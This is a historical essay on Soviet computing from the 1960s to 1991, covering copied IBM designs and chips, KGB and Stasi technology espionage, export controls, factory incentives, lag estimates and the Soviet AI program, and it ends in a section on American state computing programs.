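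Central control also meant that one customer's requirements applied to everyone. In January 1969 the chief designers gave military inspectors the final say over the project, against Hungarian and Czechoslovak objections. The Ministry of Defense required all equipment to withstand a shock of 15 times the force of gravity, which made the machines heavier and more expensive. The ministry bought no more than 20 percent of them, and Przhijalkovskiy complains that civilian buyers paid for strength they did not need. Levin defends the policy, arguing that military production standards kept quality high. That claim is hard to accept for the civilian machines, given the breakdowns that users reported.

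The planners also paid little attention to minicomputers before 1970, which Levin finds strange in retrospect. The intergovernmental commission took them up in 1974 and chose to follow another American design, the Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-11. A government that picks one AI system for all its laboratories risks a similar mistake, because it has to guess which uses will matter.

A Polish computer is the best argument for allowing several designs under one standard. In 1974 engineers in Wrocław, working outside the joint program, finished the ES-1032. It followed the common architecture but used American-type circuits with no Soviet equivalent and larger circuit boards than the rules allowed. Its processor, memory and input-output channels fit in one cabinet, while the Soviet ES-1022 and ES-1033 needed three. Officials in Moscow argued fiercely over whether to admit it, and eventually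 changed the rules. The Soviet Union never imported the ES-1032, but Przhijalkovskiy credits it with prompting the ES-1022 and ES-1033, which became the most popular machines in the range.

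## Copied chips, industrial espionage and export controls, 1962 to 1991

The engineers who reproduced IBM's System/360 for the Soviet bloc designed their own circuits but depended on the Ministry of Electronics Industry for chips. The ministry's engineers were copying American parts.

A chip, or integrated circuit, holds many transistors and the connections between them on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor invented it at the end of the 1950s. Juri Osokin, an engineer at a semiconductor plant in Riga, designed one soon afterwards. The Soviet Union had some experience of its own when it decided in 1962 to concentrate its chip industry in Zelenograd, a new town outside Moscow.

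The plan for Zelenograd came from two Americans, Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, who had worked on secret radar projects and belonged to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring. They escaped to the Soviet bloc around the time the FBI arrested Rosenberg, and lived in Leningrad as Filipp Staros and Iozef Berg. Soviet émigrés told a writer for *Physics Today* that the two had become chief designer and chief engineer of the city's main electronics design bureau. Nikita Khrushchev visited their laboratory on May 4, 1962, according to The Fab's *Soviet Silicon Valley*, a web history with no named author. Asia Times (2022) reports that he adopted their plan.

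The Computer History Museum's *The Origins of Zelenograd* credits Sarant and Barr with managing the building of Soviet microelectronics. That is probably too generous, since the account comes from Steve Usdin, a friend of Barr's who relied partly on interviews with him. Alexander Shokin ran the industry, first as head of the state committee for electronics from 1961, then as minister for twenty years after the committee became a ministry in 1965. His ministry had a monopoly on electronic components, military and civilian, so computer designers who disliked its chips had no other supplier.

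At about the time of Khrushchev's decision, a semiconductor specialist named Boris Malin came home from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first chips on sale in the United States. CPU Shack's *Soviet’s First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints an account in which Shokin called Malin and some other engineers into his office, put the chip under his microscope and told them to copy it.

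Copying was a sensible way to start, because the SN-51 was known to work, but it became a policy. The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) traced most Soviet chips to Western originals. The Soviet KR580IK80A was a modified version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor, and the ministry worked Intel's number into the name. Soviet engineers also copied Texas Instruments' 5400/7400 series of chips and used the copies in missiles and other weapons from the mid-1970s.

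### Why a chip is harder to copy than a machine

An engineer who takes apart a disk drive can measure the parts and have a workshop make similar ones. With a chip, he can photograph the circuit under a microscope, strip off a layer and repeat until he can redraw the whole design, but he still won't know how to manufacture it. A chip factory builds up the layers by heating silicon in furnaces, printing patterns on it with light, etching away unwanted material and adding tiny amounts of other elements. The engineer cannot tell from the finished chip how hot the furnace was, which gases were in it, or how the factory kept out dust.

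Making a copied chip also requires very pure silicon and the machines for each step. The Soviet Union bought both abroad. It bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, mostly from the United States, West Germany and Japan, before Western governments restricted sales in 1980.

The hardest thing to copy is yield, the share of chips that work. In a textbook model, fatal defects fall at random on the silicon, and the yield is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimeter and *A* is the area of the chip. Suppose a good factory has one fatal defect per square centimeter and a poor one has five. For a chip of 0.25 square centimeters, the good factory's yield is 78 percent and the poor one's is 29 percent. For a chip of one square centimeter, the yields are 37 percent and 0.7 percent. A factory that could make small chips at a tolerable cost might therefore fail almost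 completely with larger ones, even with a perfect copy of the design. The armed forces could afford to pick out the few good chips, but a maker of office computers could not.

The Department of Defense predicted in 1985 that copying chips would soon get much harder, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and master more complicated processing. Each copy would take longer, so the department expected the gap in microelectronics to widen.

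### Ordering technology from abroad

The state organized the collection of Western technology much as it organized weapons projects. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the work was directed by the Military-Industrial Commission, which could make weapons plans binding on ministries. Design bureaus in twelve industries requested foreign documents or equipment. The commission compiled the requests into a list, set priorities and spending limits, and assigned each item to one or more collectors, including the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), the Academy of Sciences, trade officials and the East European spy services.

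In the mid-1970s, the Ministry of Radio Industry requested documents on three models of IBM's System/370, and the KGB was assigned to obtain them. Another request was for an American machine that tested memory chips. The Soviets obtained one and copied its design, which saved them several hundred person-years of work.

The commission set aside about half a billion rubles a year for purchases. Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests, about half of them for the electronics and communications industries. They brought back around 100,000 documents a year, about 90 percent of them unclassified. For several years, NASA was the best unclassified source on aerospace.

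Stolen technology also affected which projects Soviet officials approved. They compared every major project with the best Western equivalent before approving it, and designers had to repeat the comparison at later stages. A designer whose idea had no Western equivalent must have found it harder to win approval.

A second operation bought equipment in bulk for Soviet factories. The buyers used dummy companies, false export papers and independent smugglers. In one year of the early 1970s they illegally acquired 99 furnaces for adding impurities to silicon, 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 10 machines for aligning the printed patterns and three chip testers. By the early 1980s they had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment. Richard Mueller, a West German who at one time ran more than 75 firms, delivered computers and chipmaking machines worth at least tens of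 millions of dollars between 1978 and 1983. In late 1983 Swedish and West German authorities seized much of his shipment to the Soviet Union of seven American VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips.

### The Farewell documents

Western governments learned how large the operation was from Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated material for Directorate T, the scientific branch that the KGB had set up in 1970. In 1981 he began working for French intelligence, which called him Farewell, and he photographed about 4,000 KGB documents. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that July. The documents included the names of more than 200 officers of Line X, the directorate's field service, and more than 100 leads to people it had recruited.

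Gus Weiss, who worked for the National Security Council, writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that he and a few colleagues had suspected an organized espionage campaign since the early 1970s, when Soviet delegations began touring American companies. One visitor to Boeing had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. But intelligence officials had told Weiss there was no evidence of a plan. After the Farewell papers arrived, Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and sources, and Line X collapsed in Europe. The KGB arrested Vetrov over a stabbing, discovered his spying and executed him in 1983.

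Weiss also says that in January 1982 he proposed feeding doctored products to Line X, and that flawed chips then ended up in Soviet military equipment. There is little to check the story against, because he was describing his own idea and by his account the Soviets never detected it.

The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 study of export controls, explains that the Defense Department took its figures from the same papers, so they don't independently confirm Weiss's. The papers also contain Soviet ministries' estimates of how much they had gained, and the department acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate such savings. The counts of documents and equipment are probably more reliable than the claims about years saved.

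### CoCom

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on sales to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). By 1985 it had fifteen members, all in NATO except Japan. The members agreed on a list of restricted goods, and each government issued its own export licenses. The list began with weapons and grew to cover civilian products with military uses, such as computers and chipmaking machines.

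Weiss ran the study behind the American computer export rules of 1974. The rules let companies export moderately more powerful computers but banned exports of the largest ones, which could help with nuclear weapons and codebreaking. They also limited sales of the technology for making computers.

CoCom's members applied its list differently. *Export Controls*, a critical essay, complains that the United States set far tighter limits than its allies did, so customers denied a license often just bought elsewhere. *Balancing the National Interest*, a National Academies panel report, estimated that controls cost the United States 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that the panel found the controls had not significantly improved national security. The panel's own summary is milder, calling controls appropriate when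 the allies applied them together and describing American efforts to strengthen them since the late 1970s as necessary.

### How much of the lag the controls explain

The best evidence that the controls mattered is how much the Soviets gained by evading them. The Defense Department estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, and attributed most of the Soviet gain to illegally acquired equipment. If smuggled machines helped that much, legal purchases would presumably have helped more, since the manufacturers would have trained the operators and repaired the machines.

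The department wanted tighter controls, so it had reason to stress what smuggling had achieved. Other estimates of the lag are longer. Weiss puts it at more than a decade for computers and microelectronics in the 1970s, and Roald Sagdeev, who had been Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, wrote in 1994 that it was 15 years. These estimates do not all cover the same thing. A few good production lines for military chips could be five years behind while ordinary office computers were 15 years behind.

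Several facts suggest that most of the lag had causes other than export controls. CoCom was already in place in the 1950s, when Soviet computer designers stayed fairly close to the West, although chips later made designers much more dependent on specialized equipment. Western governments guarded weapons technology most strictly, yet the Defense Department rated Soviet technology in explosives and in sensors for tanks and artillery as roughly equal to the West's or slightly better. Weiss's study also concluded that the Soviet Union could not have paid for many Western computers even if the rules had allowed the sales.

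The Defense Department itself attributed Soviet dependence on foreign technology to poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West. It also thought Soviet engineers were good at basic research but weak at turning advanced devices into products that factories could mass-produce. Controls on equipment would have made that weakness worse but did not create it.

Export controls probably added a few years to the Soviet lag in chipmaking and kept the most powerful Western computers out of the country, but the Soviet Union would have lagged substantially even without the controls. American limits on chip sales to China now raise the same question of how much a country would have achieved without such restrictions.

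### What East Germany gained from spying

Nobody has measured what the Soviet economy gained from espionage, but *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates how much spying narrowed East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany between 1970 and 1989. It uses a surviving database in which the foreign branch of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, logged the scientific and technical material it received from abroad.

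An earlier version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), explains the method in detail. The database holds 189,725 items from nearly 3,000 informants. Each item has a date, a source and keywords, and the economists used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors. About 100,000 of those concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

For each sector they calculated total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labor and capital does not explain. They then tested whether the productivity gap with West Germany shrank more over three years when a sector had received more stolen information, relative to its output, in the previous three. They controlled for lasting differences between sectors, changes that affected all sectors at once, patent applications and the initial size of the gap. An increase of one standard deviation in stolen information narrowed the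 gap by about 7 percentage points.

The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it was. To account for this, the economists used only the flow of information predicted from informants already in place in 1970, and separately studied what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects than their main method. They also found no significant narrowing of the gap between West Germany and 18 other countries, which did not receive the Stasi's material.

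The 2020 article concludes that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as productivity about 15 percent higher with the spying, worth roughly 10 billion euros a year. The 2017 version estimated a relative loss of only about 2 percent without the spying. West German productivity was 189 percent above East Germany's in 1989, and would have been about 195 percent above it. The direction of the effect looks solid, but its size clearly depends on the method of calculation.

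Most of the benefit came from a few items. Stasi evaluators rated under 3 percent of the items they graded as "very valuable", and those had by far the largest effect per item. Spying helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to West German levels, probably because engineers there could understand and use what they received. Soviet physicists had been in a similar position with the stolen bomb designs.

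East German sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, but the result suggests that spying replaced some of the country's own work. The Stasi counted this as a saving, which it was in the short run. In a Science article reposted by OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up", not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

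Kristie Macrakis, a historian who spent more than a decade studying the Stasi's databases, told *Science* that the economists had quantified what she had already found. But according to Georgia Tech, she considers the program ultimately a failure, partly because the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that research needs. Her main example is the one-megabit memory chip. The head of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples in November 1986, and agents delivered manufacturing information and a chip in 1988. Macrakis says espionage reached its limits with this project, which was far more demanding than copying an IBM 360. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* is more skeptical of the Stasi's economic usefulness in general, though it argues from the case of a single agent.

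Macrakis and Glitz and Meyersson can both be right, because Glitz and Meyersson measured average gains across all industry, while Macrakis looked at the most advanced projects. The results do not transfer directly to the Soviet Union. East German agents shared a language and a border with their main target, and East German factories were better than Soviet ones at using what they got.

### The arithmetic of a lag

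A lag of a few years can mean a large gap in performance. If performance doubles every two years, a follower *T* years behind has 2^(−*T*/2) of the leader's performance. A steady six-year lag therefore leaves the follower with one eighth, and a three-year lag leaves it with about 35 percent. The table also shows the results if performance doubles every year.

| Lag | Follower's share, doubling every two years | Follower's share, doubling every year |
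|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 35% | 1/8 |
| 6 years | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 12 years | 1/64 | 1/4,096 |

On the slower schedule, cutting a lag from twelve years to six makes the follower's performance eight times higher relative to the leader's. If a lag in manufacturing translated fully into performance, the Defense Department's estimate of the Soviet gain in microelectronics was about that large. But to stay at one eighth of the leader's performance, the follower has to keep improving at the same rate as the leader, and the absolute difference still grows.

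Copying can achieve this steady state. Suppose it takes a year to obtain a new chip, two years to work out how to make it and three years to bring it into production. Each Soviet chip then appears six years after the American one, however quickly the Americans develop new chips. Better spies, engineers or factories can shorten these stages, but a copier cannot start until the original exists, so the lag never falls below zero. If each generation of chips takes longer to work out than the last, the lag grows.

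To take the lead, a country has to build something new, which takes designers who are used to choosing their own direction. East Germany's falling patent applications suggest that copying can use up the money and people needed for such work. A country that copies for twenty years may save a good deal on research but end up with few designers who can work without a design to copy.

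## Factories, users and the Soviet AI program, 1965 to 1991

A Soviet copy of an American computer, however good, was useful only once a factory director switched production from the old model to the new one. Directors usually had good reasons to delay. The American economist Joseph Berliner explained them in *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976), a study of the system after the 1965 economic reform. Most Western writers on Soviet planning had concentrated on the planners, but Berliner examined how prices, rules, incentives and the organization of industry affected an enterprise director's decision to introduce something new.

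He did no interviews for the book and relied on about ten years of publications by Soviet officials, economists and journalists. Michael Kaser, who reviewed the book, suspected that insiders would have disputed some of the conclusions. But the bonus rules were public, and Soviet writers complained about them openly.

Factory directors earned their bonuses mainly by meeting current output targets, and retooling was slow. The official price of a new product rarely covered the cost and risk of introducing it, and directors had little trouble selling the old one because most goods were scarce. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, which draws on Berliner, concludes that innovation in most Soviet industries was "uncertain, unprofitable and unnecessary".

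### A director's arithmetic

An example with invented numbers shows how strong these incentives could be. Suppose a factory must make 100 computers a month. Its director gets a bonus of 100 rubles for each month it meets the target, and nothing if it falls one machine short. A new model would do twice the work of the old one, but while the workers learn to build it, the factory would make 40 machines in the first month, 60 in the second and 80 in the third before returning to 100.

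| First year (invented numbers) | Keep the old model | Switch to the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Computers made | 1,200 | 1,080 |
| Work they can do, measured in old computers | 1,200 | 2,160 |
| Director's bonuses | 1,200 rubles | 900 rubles |

Switching to the better machine gives the country the equivalent of 960 old computers, but the factory's director loses 300 rubles. An American factory would also lose output during the switch, but its owners could charge more for a better machine, and a competitor might take their customers if they refused to switch.

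The director does not recover his loss in the second year, because planners based each target on what the factory had produced before, a practice economists call the ratchet. Grigoriadis, in lecture notes that cite Berliner's early work, describes the targets as "always up, never down". Suppose that by December the workers could make 110 of the new computers a month. If the director reveals this, next year's target becomes 110, the bonus stays at 100 rubles, and one late delivery of parts can cost him a month's bonus. If he hides the extra capacity, the country loses ten computers a month.

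In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues question the conventional view that managers responded to the ratchet by producing below capacity. A director who expected to change jobs soon, for instance, would have had little reason to worry about next year's target. But the 300 rubles lost in the first year do not depend on the ratchet.

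Planners could have offered a director more than 300 rubles to make the switch, and they tried something similar by setting targets for innovation and allowing higher prices for new products. But officials found it hard to tell real improvements from superficial ones, and buyers usually had to take whatever was available. Some buyers even benefited from higher prices, because their own targets rewarded them for using expensive inputs. Directors could therefore profit from products that were new in name only. Better incentives would have required planners to know more about what users needed, so the incentive problem was partly the knowledge problem that Hayek described.

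Excusing a factory from part of its normal output worked better. The Soviet Union had been buying machines for grinding tiny ball bearings from the American firm Bryant, and in the 1970s the Il'ich plant in Leningrad developed its own. Top officials followed the project closely. The Ministry of Instruments gave it millions of rubles and relieved the plant of some of its other production, which removed much of the penalty in the example above. The plant had made 53 machines by 1977. A second factory joined in, and output reached 209 in 1978 and 234 in 1979, according to Soviet press reports cited in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*. Most officially reported innovations never got beyond ten copies. The government could do this for only a few projects, since the money and factory capacity had to come from somewhere else.

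The way research and production were organized made matters worse. In a passage quoted by Cocks (1978), Berliner attributes part of the problem to the separation of research establishments from the enterprises that had to introduce their ideas. The plants that built Soviet computers had usually taken no part in designing them, although the BESM-6 was an exception.

### What users received

Many customers had to install their computers themselves. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) reports that machines arrived with many defects because plant managers lowered quality standards to meet output targets. The manuals were superficial and full of errors. Factories offered little training and mostly failed to supply basic programs, so a computer could sit unused for months because nobody on site could program it.

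Computers that did run often broke down, usually because of a fault in a printer, tape drive or other peripheral. Scientists doing critical work kept more spare equipment than Western users would have thought reasonable. Prices were high, too. The small Mir-1, made from 1966 to 1969, cost 50,000 rubles, while an American Hewlett-Packard machine that could do nearly the same job cost about $5,000.

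Scientists and engineers coped better with the computers than accountants, because they had the training to fix and program them. The CIA listed 1,220 installations, about a fifth of all the computers the Soviet Union had made. Research institutes had 49 percent of them, factories and other production organizations 26 percent, and government offices 14 percent. Military organizations had 2 percent, a figure the CIA considered too low because of Soviet secrecy.

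Dissatisfied users could not switch to a better supplier, and a factory that sent engineers to repair a customer's computer gained almost nothing toward its own targets. The five-year plan for 1971 to 1975 called for better service, but the CIA doubted that service would improve while factories' rewards stayed the same. It seems to have been right. One ministry tried to set up service teams in the mid-1970s, but in 1985 the CIA still listed "very poor customer support" among the reasons for the Soviet lag.

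In July 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, a new law required enterprises to choose their own products, find their own suppliers, compete for sales and seek profit. Berliner (1992) reports in *Reconstructing the Soviet Planned Economy* that many directors feared they would not find suppliers or buyers, so they begged their ministries for "state orders", which worked like the old targets. In the first year, these orders covered 90 to 100 percent of output in some industries.

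The state also kept control of most prices. The only enterprise that made disposable syringes switched to other products because syringes were unprofitable, and hospitals ran out. Directors now had a reason to respond to prices, but those prices did not reflect what people needed. The reform is therefore weak evidence of how Soviet factories would have behaved with real competition.

### How many computers, and how far behind

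The computer production figures come from the CIA. The number of computers in operation comes from *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, which gives a total of 24,000 for Western Europe on the same date.

| | Soviet Union | United States | American figure as a multiple of the Soviet one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers made, 1955–1969 | 5,200 | 90,000 | 17 |
| Computers in operation, January 1970 | 5,500 | 62,500 | 11 |
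| Computers made in 1970 | 800 | 16,000 | 20 |

The two Soviet totals cannot both be exact, since more machines were in operation than the CIA thought the country had ever made. The CIA had probably missed a few hundred, and some of the machines in operation may have been imports. The difference is small compared with the gap between the Soviet Union and the United States. The CIA also found that Soviet output was about as far behind in value as in numbers, which matters because a simple count treats a Mir-1 as equal to a BESM-6.

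The Soviet Union probably had more than 25,000 computers by the mid-1970s, and the number had grown much faster than in the 1960s. But in 1984, only about a third of Soviet plants with more than 500 workers had access to a large computer, compared with nearly all American plants of that size.

Estimates of the lag in years vary much more. In 1950 Lavrent'ev told his staff that they were 10 to 15 years behind. Later estimates were usually lower, although they measured different things.

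| Year of estimate | Who made it | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, head of the state commission on computing | Software | About 9 years |
| 1971 | CIA | The business computer the Soviet Union might be able to make by 1975 | 11 years |
| 1977 | CIA | General-purpose computers | About 7 years |
| 1985 | CIA | Seven kinds of computer technology | 3 to more than 10 years |
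| 1985 | US Department of Defense | Microelectronics | 4 to 6 years |

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measured the Soviet lag from when an American company first delivered a civilian product to when a Soviet product with the same functions first appeared. The lag was three to five years for memory chips, four to six for microprocessors and about ten for large, fast disk drives. Soviet copies of particular American microprocessors had appeared four to seven years after the originals.

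This method understates the follower's lag, because a first delivery counts the same whether the factory makes fifty units or a million. The CIA thought that including quantity and quality would add at least several years to the lag. Western and Japanese companies shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. American manufacturers said that huge production runs had helped them find and fix the faults in their processes, so low output probably also slowed Soviet engineers down.

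A factory that the Soviet Union bought from Japan shows why first deliveries can mislead. The plant, in Yerevan, made plated-wire memory, which stores data in thin magnetic film on wires and keeps it when the power fails. The Japanese handed it over in December 1976, the year they stopped making such memory themselves. It was supposed to produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of capacity, apparently because the Soviet metals were poor.

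Unlike Lavrent'ev and the Defense Department, the CIA had no obvious stake in its 1985 figures, but it based them on information about civilian machines and assumed that military ones were similar. Soviet military computers could have been more advanced than the CIA estimated, as Kartsev's radar computers had been in the 1960s.

Berliner cites a group of engineers and economists at the University of Birmingham who compared Soviet and Western technology across industries, including steelmaking, chemical engineering and computers. They found no evidence that the overall gap widened between 1956 and 1976, though the Soviet Union lagged most in fast-moving fields such as microelectronics. Western technology was advancing quickly in those years, so Soviet technology must have been too. Berliner sees some widening after 1976, especially in microelectronics. Because the Birmingham result covers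 many industries, the gap in computers may have grown while others shrank.

A reasonable estimate of the Soviet lag in the mid-1980s is five to ten years for most computer products and longer for the equipment used with them. Roald Sagdeev's later figure of 15 years is plausible for what an ordinary office could get. No single number can describe the gap, because access to computers depended so much on who the user was.

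### Personal computers and the schools

Personal computers, which spread through Western homes and offices in the early 1980s, were harder for the Soviet system to supply than mainframes. They needed large numbers of cheap, reliable chips, and their users had no priority in the plan. The Ministry of Radio Industry doubted that a computer could ever be personal. In 1978 three employees of a Moscow institute built one around the Soviet version of Intel's 8080. When the ministries showed no interest, the three published the design in *Radio* magazine for hobbyists.

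Leo Bores, an American eye surgeon and computer hobbyist, spent a week in August 1983 with the Agat, a Soviet computer based on the Apple II. *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* describes his report in *Byte* magazine. The keyboard produced stray characters, the inside was a "nightmarish wiring maze", and the price was about $17,000. Only universities and similar institutions could get one. Bores probably used an early version, and later ones worked better.

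The Elektronika BK-0010, which some households could buy by 1985, cost about a fifth as much. Its processor used the instructions of the American PDP-11, but Soviet engineers designed the circuits themselves because their factories could not make the densest Western chips. The computer was always in short supply, and waiting lists were long.

Political control was another obstacle. Soviet officials had long guarded photocopiers, and a computer with a printer could copy banned writing much faster than a typist. The CIA believed in 1985 that officials' fear of losing control over information restricted access to computers. At least by the mid-1980s, that fear probably mattered less than the factories' failure to make enough computers, because the leadership was then trying to give millions of teenagers access to them.

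In January 1985, two months before Gorbachev became leader, the Politburo approved a program for computer technology up to the year 2000, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program*. Within weeks of taking office, Gorbachev announced a plan to put personal computers in every classroom. The leaders expected large productivity gains from computers and automation, but they knew the school program would take years to bring benefits. Schools received 87,808 of the 111,000 computers planned for 1986 to 1988, or 79 percent, which was a better result than the Unified System achieved in its early years. About 60,000 of the machines were BK-0010s.

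### Elbrus

The first of Burtsev's Elbrus supercomputers, from around 1980, could start two instructions at once and run them out of program order, so that a slow instruction did not hold up everything behind it. The processor analyst Keith Diefendorff later judged this to be almost 15 years ahead of comparable Western processors. IBM had used out-of-order execution in a large computer in the 1960s, so his claim fits the combination of techniques better than either one alone.

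Elbrus had an advanced design but was not a world-class supercomputer. The first American commercial supercomputer reached a customer in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985. It considered supercomputers and fast disks the two most serious weaknesses in Soviet hardware.

Few scientists could use an Elbrus. A reader of *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* recalls visiting computer facilities in Novosibirsk as an American exchange student in 1989. His hosts told him their latest Elbrus was off limits to guests. A BESM-6 was still in use there, and the staff had IBM personal computers in their offices.

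### AI as a way of controlling systems

Soviet scientists had set up official bodies for artificial intelligence by the early 1970s, though most of these scientists denied that a machine could think. Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (2023), traces this view to arguments over cybernetics but warns against attributing it to Party pressure alone, since enthusiasts for cybernetics and independent-minded philosophers held it too. They argued that calculation was different from creative work and that people learn to think from one another, so a theory of thought based only on the brain would leave out something essential.

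In 1961 Anatoly Dneprov, an engineer who wrote science fiction, published a story about 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium who pass ones and zeros to each other according to fixed rules. They later learn that they have translated a phrase from Portuguese into Russian without understanding what they were doing. Dneprov's character concludes that a machine that does the same cannot be thinking. The American philosopher John Searle made much the same argument in 1980 with his "Chinese room". The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov disagreed in part. He thought scientists could in principle model the mind, though he was "a big sceptic" about the machines of his day.

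The people who ran the Soviet program saw AI as a tool for managing systems too complicated for ordinary mathematics. Two men named Pospelov led the program. Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general and specialist in automatic control, headed the Academy's first AI council, set up in 1973, and an AI section added the next year. The mathematician Dmitry Pospelov supplied the main theory, which he called situational management.

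Dmitry Pospelov proposed giving the computer a description closer to ordinary language than a mathematical formula. One of his examples was a seaport. A planner who wants to optimize a port needs a formula for its purpose and its behavior, but a port has many purposes, and the people in it make their own decisions. Under Pospelov's approach, the computer would use terms such as "very far" and "quite far", along with typical roles and sequences of events, and reason from them roughly as an experienced dispatcher would.

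Pospelov and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin criticized the General Problem Solver, an American program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for treating thought as a walk through a maze. At each step the program chose the best of the options it had been given. Pospelov and Pushkin argued that real problems rarely come with a list of options, so a machine would have to build the maze itself from its own model of the world.

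Dmitry Pospelov drew on the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin, whose group believed that simple agents coordinate better through local contact than through orders from a center, an awkward idea for a planned economy. In 1984 Pospelov and a co-author published a popular book on it called *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*. Meanwhile Germogen Pospelov was testing Granite, a new attempt at part of what Glushkov had wanted. The system was meant to connect the ministries' separate management systems and coordinate the planning agencies.

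This definition of AI excluded some of the country's best work. Kaissa, a chess program that Mikhail Donskoy's group developed at Moscow's Institute of Control Sciences, became the world computer chess champion. Members of the AI program classed it as operations research, the mathematics of choosing the best course of action, because it searched through combinations of moves instead of imitating a human player. They had more sympathy for Pioneer, by the former world chess champion Mikhail Botvinnik, which tried to reproduce how a master thinks. Pioneer never became a competitive player. Botvinnik proposed using its method to schedule power station repairs and later to plan the national economy.

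Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who worked at the same institute as Donskoy, were also outside the AI bodies. They were developing a mathematical theory of how machines can learn from examples, the approach behind almost all of today's AI. They could continue their research outside the official program because the Academy supported this kind of work under labels such as "adaptive systems". Few American AI researchers of the 1970s would have expected learning from examples to succeed either. But when one program defines a field, researchers with a different approach have to find support elsewhere, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis were able to do.

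Secrecy seems to have done less damage to Soviet AI than to missile defense. In September 1975 the main international AI conference met in Tbilisi, with 220 foreign scientists, more than 100 of them American. A Soviet participant described the American papers as narrow and lacking in theory "but effective". Two years later a Soviet group toured MIT, Stanford, IBM and Xerox. Contacts cooled after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the arrest of the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov.

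Soviet AI specialists concluded from these meetings that their theory was about as good as the Americans' but that they were behind in money, training, equipment and applications. In 1975 the country had 30 to 35 people who could lead an AI project. Germogen Pospelov estimated in 1986 that 250 were working in the field, compared with probably several thousand in the United States. He had a reason to stress the gap because he was asking the Academy for support, but the field still had no journal, research center or university department of its own.

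Pospelov told the Academy in the same report that AI in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist". He still wanted the country to develop AI as a set of methods for getting computers to produce results that normally require human creativity. He argued that Soviet AI was weak for the same reasons as Soviet computers and software, and he asked for a separate council on artificial intelligence.

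The Academy's leadership agreed in September 1986, and the council began work in 1987 under the division responsible for computing, which brought it closer to the electronics industry. The Academy made AI a high priority and recommended reopening computational linguistics departments that had closed in Moscow, Novosibirsk and Kiev. A Soviet Association for Artificial Intelligence followed in 1989. By then Gorbachev's reformers hoped that markets would coordinate the economy, a job the Pospelovs had designed their systems to do.

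## State computing programs in the United States, Japan and France, 1950 to 1993

Governments outside the Soviet Union also shaped their countries' computer industries. In the 1950s the American government supplied about three-quarters of the money in the computer field, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development. Anyone who blames the Soviet lag on state involvement itself has to explain why the United States did not fall behind too.

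American officials, however, directed computing much less centrally than Soviet officials did. The Navy, the Air Force, the Army and the Atomic Energy Commission each bought or built computers for their own purposes, and no central authority chose among their projects. The National Bureau of Standards had ordered the first Univac computers for other agencies, and when these ran late it built its own machine, which was working in 1950. Critics could fairly complain of waste and duplication.

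The Soviet record suggests five features to look for in a state program: a known target, competing teams, published results or some other way for knowledge to reach engineers outside the program, customers who can refuse the product, and someone who can stop a failed line of work.

### SAGE and IBM

SAGE, short for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a network of computers that helped the US Air Force track enemy bombers. It grew out of Whirlwind, a computer that Jay Forrester's group at MIT began during the Second World War as part of a Navy flight simulator. Forrester first planned to spend $875,000, but by 1947 he expected the computer alone to cost almost $3 million. The Office of Naval Research planned to cut its annual funding for the project from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951. Whirlwind survived because George Valley, an MIT physicist who led an Air Force committee on air defense,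 saw a use for it and persuaded the Air Force, which could make its own funding decision, to take over most of the cost.

Forrester had started with electrostatic storage tubes, similar to the ones Lebedev was struggling to get for the BESM, and found them expensive and unreliable. His group replaced them with magnetic core memory, which stores each binary digit in a tiny magnetic ring. By 1953 Whirlwind ran entirely on core memory, and within five years cores had replaced every other kind of computer memory.

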